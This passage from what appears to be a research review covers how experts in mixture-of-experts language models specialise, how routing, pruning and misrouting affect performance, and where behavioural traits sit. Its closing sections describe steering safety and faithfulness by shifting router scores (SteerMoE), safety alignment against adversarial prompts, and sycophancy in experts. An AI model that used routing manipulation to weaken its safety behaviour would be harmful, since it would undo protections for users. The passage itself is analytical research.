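Labels can also be too narrow for the top passages. One expert in layer 15 of OLMoE responds after words such as "to" and "can", and promotes verbs. Its label mentions only verbs about achievement and overcoming, because a few passages contained words such as "prevail". In the test, the label matched one of the ten true passages and no false ones, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18.

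### Comparing what experts receive and write

To check the labels with a numerical measure, Herbst and colleagues sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into groups of related tokens. They compared P, the distribution of an expert's tokens over the groups, with Q, the average distribution for the layer's experts. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap:

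M = (P + Q) / 2

score = ½ Σ P · log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q · log₂(Q / M)

For routing specialisation, they applied the measure to the tokens that the router sends to an expert. For functional specialisation, they applied it to the tokens that the expert's output promotes. In both cases, they subtracted the score that random sampling alone would produce. The table shows three OLMoE experts, with the vocabulary divided into 10 groups and then into 5,000.

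| Expert | Main role | Routing specialisation (10 → 5,000 groups) | Functional specialisation (10 → 5,000 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17 | Closing LaTeX brackets | 0.012 → 0.065 | 0.049 → 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59 | Terms from role-playing games | 0.028 → 0.102 | 0.106 → 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60 | Fragments of Asian and African names | 0.112 → 0.176 | 0.033 → 0.130 |

The first two experts receive an ordinary mix of tokens but promote an unusual one. The role-playing expert mostly receives words such as "and", "of" and "into", then promotes terms such as "raid", "spell" and "dungeon" when they fit the context. Counting the tokens it receives would not reveal this. The expert for names receives distinctive input but promotes a wide variety of word fragments.

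Across OLMoE's late layers, functional specialisation was much higher when the vocabulary was divided into 5,000 groups than into 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects, but dividing the vocabulary more finely generally raises the score anyway. For example, an expert that promotes only one token scores 0.31 with two equally common groups and 0.55 with four.

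The coarse groups also do not correspond to subjects. One of the 10 groups consists of word fragments such as "analys" and "correl", and one of the 50 in a finer division consists of three-digit numbers. A recognisable economics group appears in the division into 1,000. An expert on economics could therefore score low with 10 groups and high with 1,000, just as an expert with a narrow task could.

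An expert with a high score may do one narrow task or a few unrelated ones, because the score measures how much the expert differs from the rest of the layer. With 5,000 groups, an expert that promotes only words about bees and words about graphics chips would score almost as high as one that promotes only words about bees.

### Predicting an expert's effect from its label

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether labels predict what experts do on new text. They picked ten experts at random from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE and had a language model write 20 examples to fit each label. Each example had a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

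They then ranked the layer's experts by how much each directly raised the score of the target word. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. 80% of the time, the router did not select the labelled expert on control sentences written for other experts.

The control result is weaker than it sounds. OLMoE selects 8 of its 64 experts per token, so it leaves out any given expert 87.5% of the time on average. A figure of 80% means only that the router did not select the expert much more often on control sentences than it would on ordinary text. Ranking in the top eight also adds little, because only the eight selected experts can contribute. The useful findings are that the router consistently selected the expert on matching sentences and that the expert often ranked first.

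These findings show that a label can predict some of the cases in which an expert will be active, but not that the expert is inactive elsewhere or that the model needs it. Herbst and colleagues call the result causal, but they estimated each expert's direct effect on the target word without disabling any expert. The estimate also leaves out effects that pass through later layers, which could be large for an expert in layer 4.

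### Experts as bundles of unrelated features

*RouterInterp* starts from the fact that text contains far more narrow patterns than a layer has experts, so many patterns must share an expert. It predicts that the patterns sharing an expert will be unrelated, rather than similar enough to give the expert a recognisable subject. It calls this "superposed specialisation", by analogy with superposition in neurons.

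It gives two reasons, the first of which is interference. If two patterns that often occur together are stored in the same neurons, activity from one can be mistaken for activity from the other. Patterns that rarely occur together, such as injuries and electronic components, can share neurons with little interference. Training should therefore tend to put unrelated patterns in the same expert.

The second reason is load balancing. Experiments by Qiu and colleagues suggest that balancing over small batches gives each expert some tokens from every domain.

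An ordinary router can produce such bundles. If an expert's row in the router is (1, 1), the hidden states (2, 0) and (0, 2) both get a score of 2, although they point in unrelated directions. But Wang and colleagues showed that nearby hidden states also get similar scores, which tends to keep closely related patterns together. The interference argument therefore describes one of several pressures. The strength of the balancing pressure should depend on how each model was trained, and OpenAI has not published the batch size for gpt-oss.

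#### Counting the themes

To count an expert's themes, *RouterInterp* looks for the sparse autoencoder features that lead the router to select that expert. It estimates how much removing each feature would lower the expert's score relative to the score needed for selection. It favours features that raise this relative score on tokens the expert receives but not on other tokens. A language model describes each feature from examples, and the study groups the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

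If an expert had one coherent subject, its 20 most predictive features would all belong to one cluster. On average, they fell into 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Random features would fall into about 16.6 clusters if the clusters were equal in size:

50 · (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The experts are therefore more coherent than random collections of features, but each is far from having a single theme. The difference from chance may be smaller than it looks, because random features would occupy fewer clusters if some clusters were much larger than others.

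On the other hand, the average could hide a main theme. If ten of an expert's 20 features were about programming and the other ten each belonged to a different cluster, the count would be 11. Even an expert that specialised in one subject, such as law, might span separate clusters for citations, courtroom language and punctuation. The method also assigns each feature to only one expert, so when several experts respond to the same theme, its features are divided among them and each expert may look more mixed.

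Individual examples still support the idea of bundles. The router in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b selects expert 2 for words about injuries ("bruised", "infarct"), punctuation in code and legal citations, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors. A router responding to one broad subject would be unlikely to select the same expert for all of these. Expert 2 was chosen at random for the study.

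#### How well the explanations predict selection

*RouterInterp* combines an expert's 45 most predictive features into a single description, which a language model uses to predict when the router will select the expert. Each test has 15 passages in which the router selects the expert and 85 in which it never does. The study uses the same test to evaluate simple token counts and explanations produced by the method of Herbst and colleagues.

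| Basis for the prediction | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "selected" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Strongest contributions (method of Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 45 features (*RouterInterp*) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Herbst and colleagues reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but half of their test passages were positive, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. They also drew their positive passages from those where the expert contributed most strongly, while *RouterInterp* treats as positive any passage in which the router selects the expert.

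Low scores in the new test show that the original labels leave out many of the tokens an expert receives. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero. The labels may still be correct, because a label can describe when an expert contributes most without predicting when the router selects it, as the LaTeX expert's ordinary mix of tokens suggests.

The longer explanations are incomplete as well. In one set of tests on gpt-oss-20b, they had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64, so fewer than half of the predicted selections were correct, and the predictions missed more than a third of the real ones. Routing could be even more varied than the explanations suggest, or part of it may not correspond to anything people can easily describe.

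### The features each expert supplies

*SAE Interprets MoE* falls between these two approaches. It describes experts by the features they supply, rather than by when they act most strongly or what gets them selected. The study had a language model describe up to 2,000 of the features that each expert dominates in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, then counted how often words appeared in these descriptions to find each expert's themes.

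Some experts have a clear subject. Java development accounts for 87% of expert 50's sampled features, compared with 2% of a sample from the other experts. Front-end web development accounts for 79% of expert 57's features, geometry for 78% of expert 1's, and arithmetic and polynomials for 59% of expert 76's. These subjects are much narrower than "code" or "mathematics".

These four experts are the study's chosen illustrations, and the labels in its table of all 128 are more mixed. One expert has the label "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness" and another has "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". Other labels combine programming with recipes, or mechanical engineering with the forms of plants. By a rough count, a tenth of the labels join themes with no obvious connection.

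The true proportion could be higher, because the labelling method hides minor themes. The language model received only a list of frequent words, could use at most nine words in its answer, and was instructed to drop the lighter themes if they did not all fit. The sparse autoencoder was also least accurate at layer 30, where it did not account for 25% of the variation in the layer's output.

Many experts handle features of text other than its subject. When the language model sorted the 128 labels into eleven groups, the largest was computing, with 28 experts. The second largest, with 21, was "text form", which covers punctuation, document structure and garbled characters. Another 15 experts deal with language in general or with names and identifiers. One expert's label refers to refusals and the framing of safety requests.

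This may help explain why counting tokens by subject shows so little specialisation. An expert for sentence endings receives tokens from text on every subject, and an expert for Java receives only a small part of the text in a broad category such as code. Both have fairly clear roles, but they would look unspecialised in a comparison of law, medicine and code.

Most features have one or two main suppliers, which is consistent with both accounts. With about a million features, each one is narrow and probably appears in similar contexts, which the router tends to send to the same experts. An expert could therefore reliably supply only Java features, or both Java and recipe features. Only the feature descriptions can distinguish these cases, and they include examples of both.

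### Domain neurons inside shared experts

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* examines whether domains have their own neurons even when they share experts. It covers six models and nine groups of text, which combine chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code with different task formats. Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of their top 6.25% of neurons, while samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% for random sets.

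Texts from one domain might share neurons only because the router sends them to the same experts. To check this, the study calculated the overlap it would get by picking the same number of neurons from each expert at random. The actual overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so texts from one domain also tend to rely on the same neurons inside an expert.

The study then looked at neurons that were important for only one group. For each group, between 13% and 23% of experts had significantly more than their share of these neurons, and together these experts held 66% to 83% of them. Since there are nine groups, an average expert has more than its share for one or two. The router also selects these experts more often for their own groups, but they process other text as well.

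This preference varies in strength between models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts with many of a group's exclusive neurons received a share of that group's selections 26 percentage points higher than their share of other groups' selections. The difference was 14 points in OLMoE and 4 in the older Qwen1.5-MoE. Experts in all three models therefore specialise internally by domain, but token counts show this much more clearly in some models than in others.

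Some of the overlap between domains comes from words that occur in all of them. Task format also affects the overlap. Multiple-choice and open-ended text with the same kind of content shared only 35% of their important neurons on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. This is another reason to doubt comparisons between subjects that use only exam questions.

These results are consistent with an expert serving several domains without processing them all in the same way. Different neurons within the expert can be important for each domain, and only some are shared. An expert that appears general because it receives tokens from many domains may therefore still contain specialised parts.

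### Changes during training

An expert's internal work can change after its role in the layer seems settled. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* compares successive checkpoints from three families of open models. During pre-training, the ranking of neurons by importance kept changing even when the ranking of experts looked stable. Xue and colleagues found that routes in OpenMoE stabilised early, but this does not mean that the experts had stopped learning new functions.

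Post-training, which teaches a trained model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, changed the neuron rankings very little. Rank correlations between successive versions were above 0.99, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 during pre-training. This suggests that an expert's main functions come from pre-training, though small changes in neuron importance could still affect a model's behaviour.

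*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, which uses sparse autoencoder features to measure how far experts specialise by meaning. The index did not move in one direction during training or keep increasing as models improved. There may be an optimal amount of specialisation, as the paper suggests, but this pattern alone cannot establish that, because much else changes during training. Testing it would require varying specialisation while keeping the rest of the training the same.

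### How far the two accounts conflict

Under both the "task" and "bundle" accounts, broad subjects describe most experts poorly, and experts are not interchangeable. The accounts differ on whether an expert's narrow functions have enough in common to count as one task.

Much of the difference comes from method. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert's strongest contributions, while *RouterInterp* describes the features that get it selected, so both descriptions can be right for the same expert. The LaTeX expert, for example, may contribute strongly when a bracket needs closing but also receive many other tokens, to which it adds little or something different. *RouterInterp* also raises the possibility, without testing it, that routers group tokens by the processing they need rather than by their meaning. Inputs that look unrelated could then need the same operation.

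The choice of layer and model cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies examined layer 15 of OLMoE, where one found the LaTeX expert and the other found an average of nearly 11 clusters per expert. The number and size of experts should still matter, since a layer with 128 small experts can divide the work more finely than one with 32 larger ones. The clearest narrow subjects come from the Qwen model, which has 128 experts per layer. However, OLMoE has twice as many experts per layer as gpt-oss-20b and almost the same number of clusters per expert. *RouterInterp* did not count clusters in the Qwen model.

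The evidence best fits the view that each expert has one or a few main roles and many minor ones. Some, like the Java expert, specialise almost entirely in one subject, while others combine roles with no apparent connection. A short label is useful for finding an expert that takes part in a task, but it is a poor guide to the expert's other roles.

A more direct comparison would apply *RouterInterp*'s cluster count to the features each expert supplies, first for its strongest contributions and then for all of them. If the strong contributions fell into one or two clusters and the rest into many, each account would be right about the contributions it describes. Another test would be to disable experts. *SAE Interprets MoE* predicts that removing an expert would mainly affect the features it dominates, so removing expert 72 in layer 30 should damage the model's handling of both algorithms and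 fitness advice.

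## What changing the route does to performance in each domain

If a model handles code with one group of experts and law with another, disabling the code experts should make it worse at code but not at law, and disabling the law experts should do the reverse. Such experiments are better evidence than counts of the tokens each expert receives, because a model can use an expert often and still perform well without it. They show that different kinds of task depend partly on different parts of a model, although few separate a task's subject from its format. Other experiments show that many tokens have better routes than those the router picks, but this does little to explain why a model is good at one subject and bad at another.

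### What a fair test needs

Suppose disabling a model's supposed code experts lowers its code score from 80% to 40%. This drop alone doesn't show that those experts specialise in code, because the model's law score may have halved too, so the same experts must also be disabled for tests in other subjects. Disabling an equal number of random experts would show whether it matters which experts are missing. As with the standing committee, a stricter comparison would disable other experts that process as many tokens.

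A few experts matter so much that removing them can distort the results of any test without these controls. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three particular experts of the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text to 59.86, while removing three experts from the last layer gave 8.71. If a list of "code experts" included one of the three that raised perplexity to 59.86, disabling the list could ruin the model's output in every domain, including code.

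A test can also miss a real dependence. When two experts can do the same work, disabling either one changes little, and only disabling both shows that the domain needs that work. The result also depends on how an expert is disabled. In the toy router from the first section, which sends a token to experts A and B, lowering B's score lets C replace it, whereas setting B's output to zero leaves only A's output. A small effect may therefore mean that the model does not need the expert or that it has a good substitute.

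### Deleting the neurons a domain uses most

For each of nine groups of text, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* deleted the 10% of neurons in each layer's routed experts that mattered most for that group, and then tested the model on matching tasks. Deleting the code neurons lowered scores on two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, to 0.4% or less in all six models. Deleting the mathematics neurons lowered GSM8K scores to about 1% or less. Deleting a random 10%, as a control, lowered scores by at most 15.9 points on any test.

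The choice of neurons clearly matters, but the study tested each model only on the domain whose neurons it had deleted, so it cannot show that performance in other domains was unaffected. Many of the deleted neurons probably serve several domains. When the study selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each group, on average only 28% to 40% of them were unique to that group. A better control for the code neurons would be to delete the medical neurons and test the model on code.

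Scores near zero also exaggerate the difference between domains, because damage to a model disrupts long written answers more easily than multiple-choice ones. Deleting a random quarter of the neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 96% to below 1%. Its score on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, fell only from 83% to about 71%.

One comparison in the study does separate format from subject. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the neurons that mattered most for open-ended Chinese text lowered the score on CMMLU, another Chinese exam, from 85% to 77%. Deleting the same number of neurons, chosen for their importance to Chinese multiple-choice text, lowered it to 44%. Both sets of text were in Chinese, so much of the damage must have come from the format. In three of the other models, however, both deletions brought the score close to what random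 guessing would give.

### Pruning that spares some tasks

Pruning deletes parts of a model to save memory, and studies of it let us compare the effects on different tasks, which the deletion test does not. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B before and after two kinds of pruning, as reported in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. REAP removes half of the experts entirely. RAMPr-L, the paper's own method, removes half of the neurons, whichever experts they are in.

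| Test | Original | Half of the experts removed (REAP) | Half of the neurons removed (RAMPr-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 87.2% | 87.8% | 0.6% |
| MBPP (code) | 88.0% | 85.2% | 4.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.4% | 75.1% | 61.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 79.5% | 50.2% | 73.3% |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam) | 83.8% | 43.6% | 68.4% |

Removing experts with REAP barely affected code but badly hurt performance on the two exams. RAMPr-L had the opposite effect. Each pruned model still does well on some tests, so the losses are not general damage, and code and exam knowledge must depend to a considerable extent on different components. Format again partly explains the difference, because the code and mathematics tests require written answers. When RAMPr-L selected neurons using only text from open-ended tasks, the HumanEval score rose from 0.6% to 63.4%, while multiple-choice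 scores fell from 91% to 80% of their original level.

Fisher pruning, another method in the same comparison, gives some evidence of a difference between subjects. It deletes half of the neurons in every expert, using text from one task to decide which to keep. Qwen3-30B-A3B then scored 45% on GSM8K when that text was mathematics and 2% when it was code. Both tasks need written answers, so format alone can't explain the gap. The result also depends on differences within experts, which disabling whole experts would not reveal.

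### How many of its experts a token needs

Some researchers argue that most of the experts selected for a token are unnecessary. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeekMoE, which selects six of its 64 routed experts and also has two shared ones. They compared the hidden state after adding only the top-weighted expert's output with the state after adding all six. The cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when vectors point in the same direction, was as high as 0.95 in some layers. Using one routed expert instead of six raised perplexity by about 5% on English, French and mathematical text.

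The similarity is weak evidence because both vectors include the same residual stream. Suppose the stream is (10, 0), the top expert adds (0, 1) and all six experts together add (0, −1). The two updates are opposites, but the resulting vectors, (10, 1) and (10, −1), have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Comparing the updates alone would be more informative.

The perplexity result suggests redundancy, but it does not show that the top expert works better than the other five selected, because Chaudhari and colleagues describe no comparison with a random expert from the six. It also does not show that domains can do without their own experts, because the router still chooses the one expert separately for each token and can send French and mathematics to different experts.

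Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) came closer to the missing comparison in *From Observation to Intervention*. For 200 tokens at each of five layers in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they ranked the selected experts by each of four statistics, such as how often the router uses them. They then removed the highest-ranked expert, restored it, removed the lowest-ranked one and compared the increases in loss. None of the statistics reliably identified which removal would increase loss more. In all 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model, the average difference between the two increases was less than 0.23 of its standard deviation.

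Engmann and colleagues also ranked experts by their router weight for the token itself, the criterion *MoE Lens* relies on. This worked only in the last layer of OLMoE. The router had selected both experts in each comparison for that token, which makes the control stricter than random removal. With 200 tokens per test, though, they could have missed small effects.

A further test on OLMoE removed up to seven of a token's eight experts at one layer, starting with the highest-weighted. At the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, which corresponds to multiplying the correct token's probability by about 0.92. At the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431, a factor of about 0.65. Removing almost any of the experts in an early layer therefore does little harm, so pruning methods can succeed there without identifying the unimportant ones.

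However, averages over tokens hide exceptions. *What Gets Activated* (2026) finds that a small number of experts in DeepSeek-MoE, Qwen-MoE and Mixtral affect the output much more than the rest. Engmann and colleagues also used only Wikipedia text, so their results do not show whether the redundancy is equally present in code, law and Swahili.

### Better routes inside an unchanged model

In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model already contains better experts for a token than the ones its router selects. They had four models solve difficult problems and kept the solutions with verified correct answers. Working on one layer at a time, they took the 32 experts with the highest router scores for each token and drew 32 alternative routes from them by adding random noise to the scores. Every route used the same number of experts and therefore the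 same amount of compute.

They froze all parameters, ran the rest of the model on each route, and recorded the probability it gave to the next token in the correct solution. If the router's own route gave that token 40% and the best alternative gave it 61%, the gap was 21 percentage points.

They sorted tokens into three groups by average probability over the 32 alternatives: confident (above 90%), ambiguous (between 50% and 90%) and fragile (50% or less). MATH, AIME and HMMT are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a difficult science exam.

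| Model | Benchmark | Layer | Fragile tokens | Gap, confident (points) | Gap, ambiguous (points) | Gap, fragile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MATH | First | 7.4% | 0.3 | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MATH | Middle | 8.5% | 0.4 | 9.3 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MATH | Last | 6.9% | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME | Last | 10.5% | 0.3 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | HMMT | Last | 9.2% | 0.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
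| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPQA | Last | 5.5% | 0.2 | 11.1 | 21.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH | Last | 12.8% | 0.4 | 9.9 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | MATH | Last | 11.9% | 0.3 | 8.7 | 24.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | MATH | Last | 14.8% | 0.1 | 2.9 | 20.8 |

In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router's route was the best of the 33 routes for 52% of confident tokens on MATH, compared with 3% expected by chance. But the choice hardly mattered for these tokens, since the router's route gave the next token a probability of 99.6% and the best route gave it 99.8%. For fragile tokens, the router's route was the best only 0.8% of the time, and it gave the next token a probability of 40.2%, while the best route gave it 60.6%.

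Despite that last figure, the router is probably no worse than random. The best of 32 noisy alternatives will usually beat any single route, even a sensible one. The router's route was among the best ten for 37% of fragile tokens, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance, and its probability stayed close to the average of the alternatives. The router therefore seems to do about as well on fragile tokens as it would with random noise added to its scores. This supports Yoon and colleagues in calling it uninformative there, but gives less support to the term "misrouted", which suggests a recognisable mistake.

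Some of the gap may not reflect better reasoning. A correct solution can often continue with either "so" or "thus", and a route that raises the probability of whichever word the model happened to write would count as an improvement. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement when the original token was a lucky sample.

OLMoE is a partial exception. The route its router chose was among the ten best for 59% of fragile tokens, about twice the rate expected by chance. This agrees with Engmann and colleagues' finding that router weight predicts an expert's importance only in the last layer of OLMoE. The two studies used different versions of the model and different methods, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

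### Why training does not find these routes

Yoon and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call the counterfactual blind spot. As in the feedback loop described earlier, the prediction loss on a token reflects only the experts that the router selected. The model never ran the others, so training does not measure how well they would have done. Load balancing does not provide this information, because token counts and router probabilities cannot show which alternative would have predicted a particular token better.

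This is correct for ordinary top-k training and explains how poor choices could persist, but it may not explain the whole pattern. A router can still learn about an expert indirectly, from similar tokens sent to it, and OLMoE's router did noticeably better on fragile tokens despite having the same limitation. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one of which also learns from the losses of sampled alternative routes. Yoon and colleagues propose such training but have not tried it.

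### From better routes to a better router

Finding the best route in hindsight requires the correct next token, which isn't available during generation. A router has to choose using the hidden state alone, and a rule that picks good routes this way may not exist for every token.

Yoon and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b better routes by retraining only the last layer's router, using about 2,200 correct MATH solutions for each model. For each hard token, the training favoured the best sampled route over the current one. The models were then slightly more likely to solve AIME and HMMT problems at least once in a given number of attempts. Yoon and colleagues present this as a sign that routing causes some errors, not as a practical improvement.

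The retrained router recovered very little of the gap. On the original solutions, the router's own route was best for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6% before retraining but still below chance. The average probability of the next token in the fragile group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, and the gap grew from 19.2 to 21.9 points. The set of fragile tokens changed slightly after retraining, so these averages aren't strictly comparable, but they give no evidence that the router learned to find the better routes.

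Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, used a different signal. Their method, RoMA, assumes that similar questions should have similar routes. A separate model turns each training question into a vector, and RoMA uses these vectors to find the three most similar questions that the mixture-of-experts model answered correctly. It then retrains the routers to minimise:

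loss = prediction loss + λ · Σⱼ wⱼ · ‖r − rⱼ‖²

Here r is the list of router weights for the current question, rⱼ is the list for a similar question, wⱼ is larger for more similar questions, and λ sets the strength of the second term. If two experts have weights of (0.7, 0.3) for one question and (0.5, 0.5) for a similar one, the squared distance is 0.08, which training is designed to reduce. RoMA changes only the routers in the last five layers and compares weights only at the last token of the question.

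The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks. "Plain tuning" retrains routers without the second term. The "oracle" uses the correct answer to choose the router weights for each question.

| Model | Unchanged | Plain tuning | RoMA | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 66.6% | 70.0% | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 67.6% | 71.6% | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.0% | 75.8% | 79.5% | 83.8% |

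RoMA scored 5.5 to 8.6 points higher than the unchanged models, but plain tuning accounts for 1.8 to 4.0 of those points. In a control that used random questions as neighbours, OLMoE scored only 67.8%, less than with plain tuning, so forcing unrelated questions onto similar routes seems to cancel the benefit of training. This suggests that similarity between questions is a useful guide to routing.

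The gains may still come partly from learning to answer exam questions. The training data included science exams and common-sense tests much like some of the benchmarks, and the model chooses its answer at the last token of a question. Li, Li and Zhou also compared the possible settings on what appear to be the same benchmarks, which can make the setting they chose look better than it is. Scores improved less in mathematics, which the training data did not cover. OLMoE's score rose by 15.9 points on ARC-Challenge, a science exam, but by 3.9 on GSM8K, a mathematics test.

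Changing the route without training can have similarly uneven effects. In *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) mixed the router's choices with scores calculated from the experts' weights. With all experts kept, gpt-oss-20b gained 14.0 points on OpenBookQA, a science test, and 0.8 on WinoGrande, a test of pronouns. However, they tuned the mixture on data from the tasks. The original model also scored only 29% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. When a model starts that low, a large gain may mean that it had trouble with the test format rather than that it lacked knowledge.

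### Whether routing explains uneven competence

These results provide little evidence that bad routing makes a model weak in particular subjects. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap, weighted by share of tokens, is about 3.1 points on both GPQA and MATH, 3.8 on HMMT and 4.1 on AIME. GPQA, a science exam, therefore has as much room for improvement as MATH. The differences follow the number of hard tokens more than the subject, though three of the four benchmarks are mathematical.

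Better routing also doesn't make a model's abilities much more even. Before retraining, OLMoE scored 35.2 points higher on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, than on GSM8K. The difference was 36.4 points with RoMA and 40.4 with the oracle, which chooses routes using the correct answer. Even with the oracle, the model solved only 53% of the GSM8K problems, so most of its weakness in mathematics seems to have causes other than routing. Dense models, which have no router, can be just as uneven. In the same comparison, Mistral-7B scored 82.2% on PIQA and 37.9% on GSM8K.

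Languages are a better candidate, because a model may store a fact but retrieve it only in some languages. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B the same factual questions in up to 42 languages. For each question, they looked for experts with higher router weights in the languages where the model answered correctly. They left out the first and last layers, experts that ranked highly for many questions, and differences typical of a language as a whole.

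This left about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts per question. When Bandarkar and colleagues disabled these experts, the model stopped answering correctly in over 40% of cases. The model already got these questions wrong in some languages, so a small disturbance might be enough to change the answer. They also shuffled the expert lists between questions, which is a suitable control for this. The model still answered correctly in most cases, which they take as a sign that it stores facts redundantly across many experts.

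The experiment shows only that removing experts that help in some languages can destroy a correct answer there. It suggests that some failures in other languages happen because the router doesn't select those experts. But in the failing languages, the hidden state may already be poor before routing, in which case the different route would be a result of that state and not the cause of the failure. Forcing the router to select the same experts in a language where the model fails, and checking whether the correct answer appears, would help to distinguish these explanations.

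## Where behavioural traits are located

A model might defer to users about medicine but contradict them about code. Routing could cause this difference if separate experts handled the two subjects and training had made only the medical ones deferential. Several studies have found experts that contribute to a behavioural trait, such as deference or keeping to a supplied text, but none shows that a trait is located in one domain's experts and not in another's. Attention layers also contribute, and the model uses the same ones for every domain.

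### The argument and its premises

The argument that routing could give a model a different character in different domains has three premises:

1. Different domains use different experts.
2. Those experts store the model's behavioural traits.
3. Training on one domain changes only the experts that the domain uses.

Experts specialise partly by domain and language. Some receive far more than their share of code or scientific text, and Qwen3-30B-A3B depends on certain experts in its early layers for Swahili but hardly at all for other languages. Most experts still process several kinds of text, and the same group of experts may take part in almost every exam subject.

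The second premise requires each domain's experts to store their own version of a trait, so that deference about medicine and deference about code can change separately. A single expert that made a model equally polite on every subject would store a trait, but it wouldn't satisfy the premise. Finding a model's "sycophancy experts" therefore supports the argument only if they differ between domains.

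An expert gets no gradient from a token unless the router selects that expert for it. But ordinary training also adjusts attention, the routers and any shared experts, unless the developer freezes them. Text from two domains with no routed experts in common would still pass through the same attention layers and any shared experts. Changing one early expert can also alter the input that many later experts receive through the residual stream.

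Shared components would weaken a difference between domains without necessarily removing it. Suppose one number in the hidden state represents deference, and training on medical text makes expert A add 1 to it. If A has a router weight of 0.3 on medical tokens and 0.1 on code tokens, deference rises by 0.3 for medicine and 0.1 for code. If the same training also makes attention add 0.2 for every token, the totals are 0.5 and 0.3. The model becomes more deferential in both domains, but more so in medicine.

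### Switching experts on and off

One way to test the second premise is to change which experts run and see whether behaviour changes. Fayyaz and colleagues (2025) did this with SteerMoE. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) describes the method in two steps. It first finds experts linked to a behaviour by comparing paired prompts, such as safe and unsafe ones, and then raises or lowers those experts' router scores while the model generates text.

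Fayyaz and colleagues used the method to control safety and faithfulness, and found the relevant experts mostly in the middle layers. If changing only the routing changes behaviour, the choice of experts must matter. But the trait may still be stored partly outside those experts, because the newly selected experts' outputs also change what attention and later layers receive.

The effect can also be small. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that SteerMoE raised the share of harmless responses by only two to four percentage points in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The prompts were adversarial and the researchers were testing a rival method, so SteerMoE may do better on ordinary prompts.

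Methods that change which experts the router selects can't switch off a shared expert, because the router does not choose it. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) activates and deactivates routed experts in four recent models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose shared expert stays on throughout. Changing the routing would not remove a trait stored in that shared expert.

Bai and colleagues (2025) first trained the routers to find the experts responsible for context faithfulness, which means relying on a supplied text instead of on what the model learned in training. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, adopt this approach because load balancing spreads tokens over many experts, so the original routing may not show which experts suit a task. Once the routers have adapted, developers can train only the experts that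 the routers now select most.

This method is a sensible way to improve a trait, but it is weak evidence of where the trait was originally located, because its first stage changes the routes that it later measures. Context faithfulness is also useful in law, medicine and programming. If one group of experts provided it in all three, the model would behave more uniformly across domains.

### Sycophancy in experts and attention

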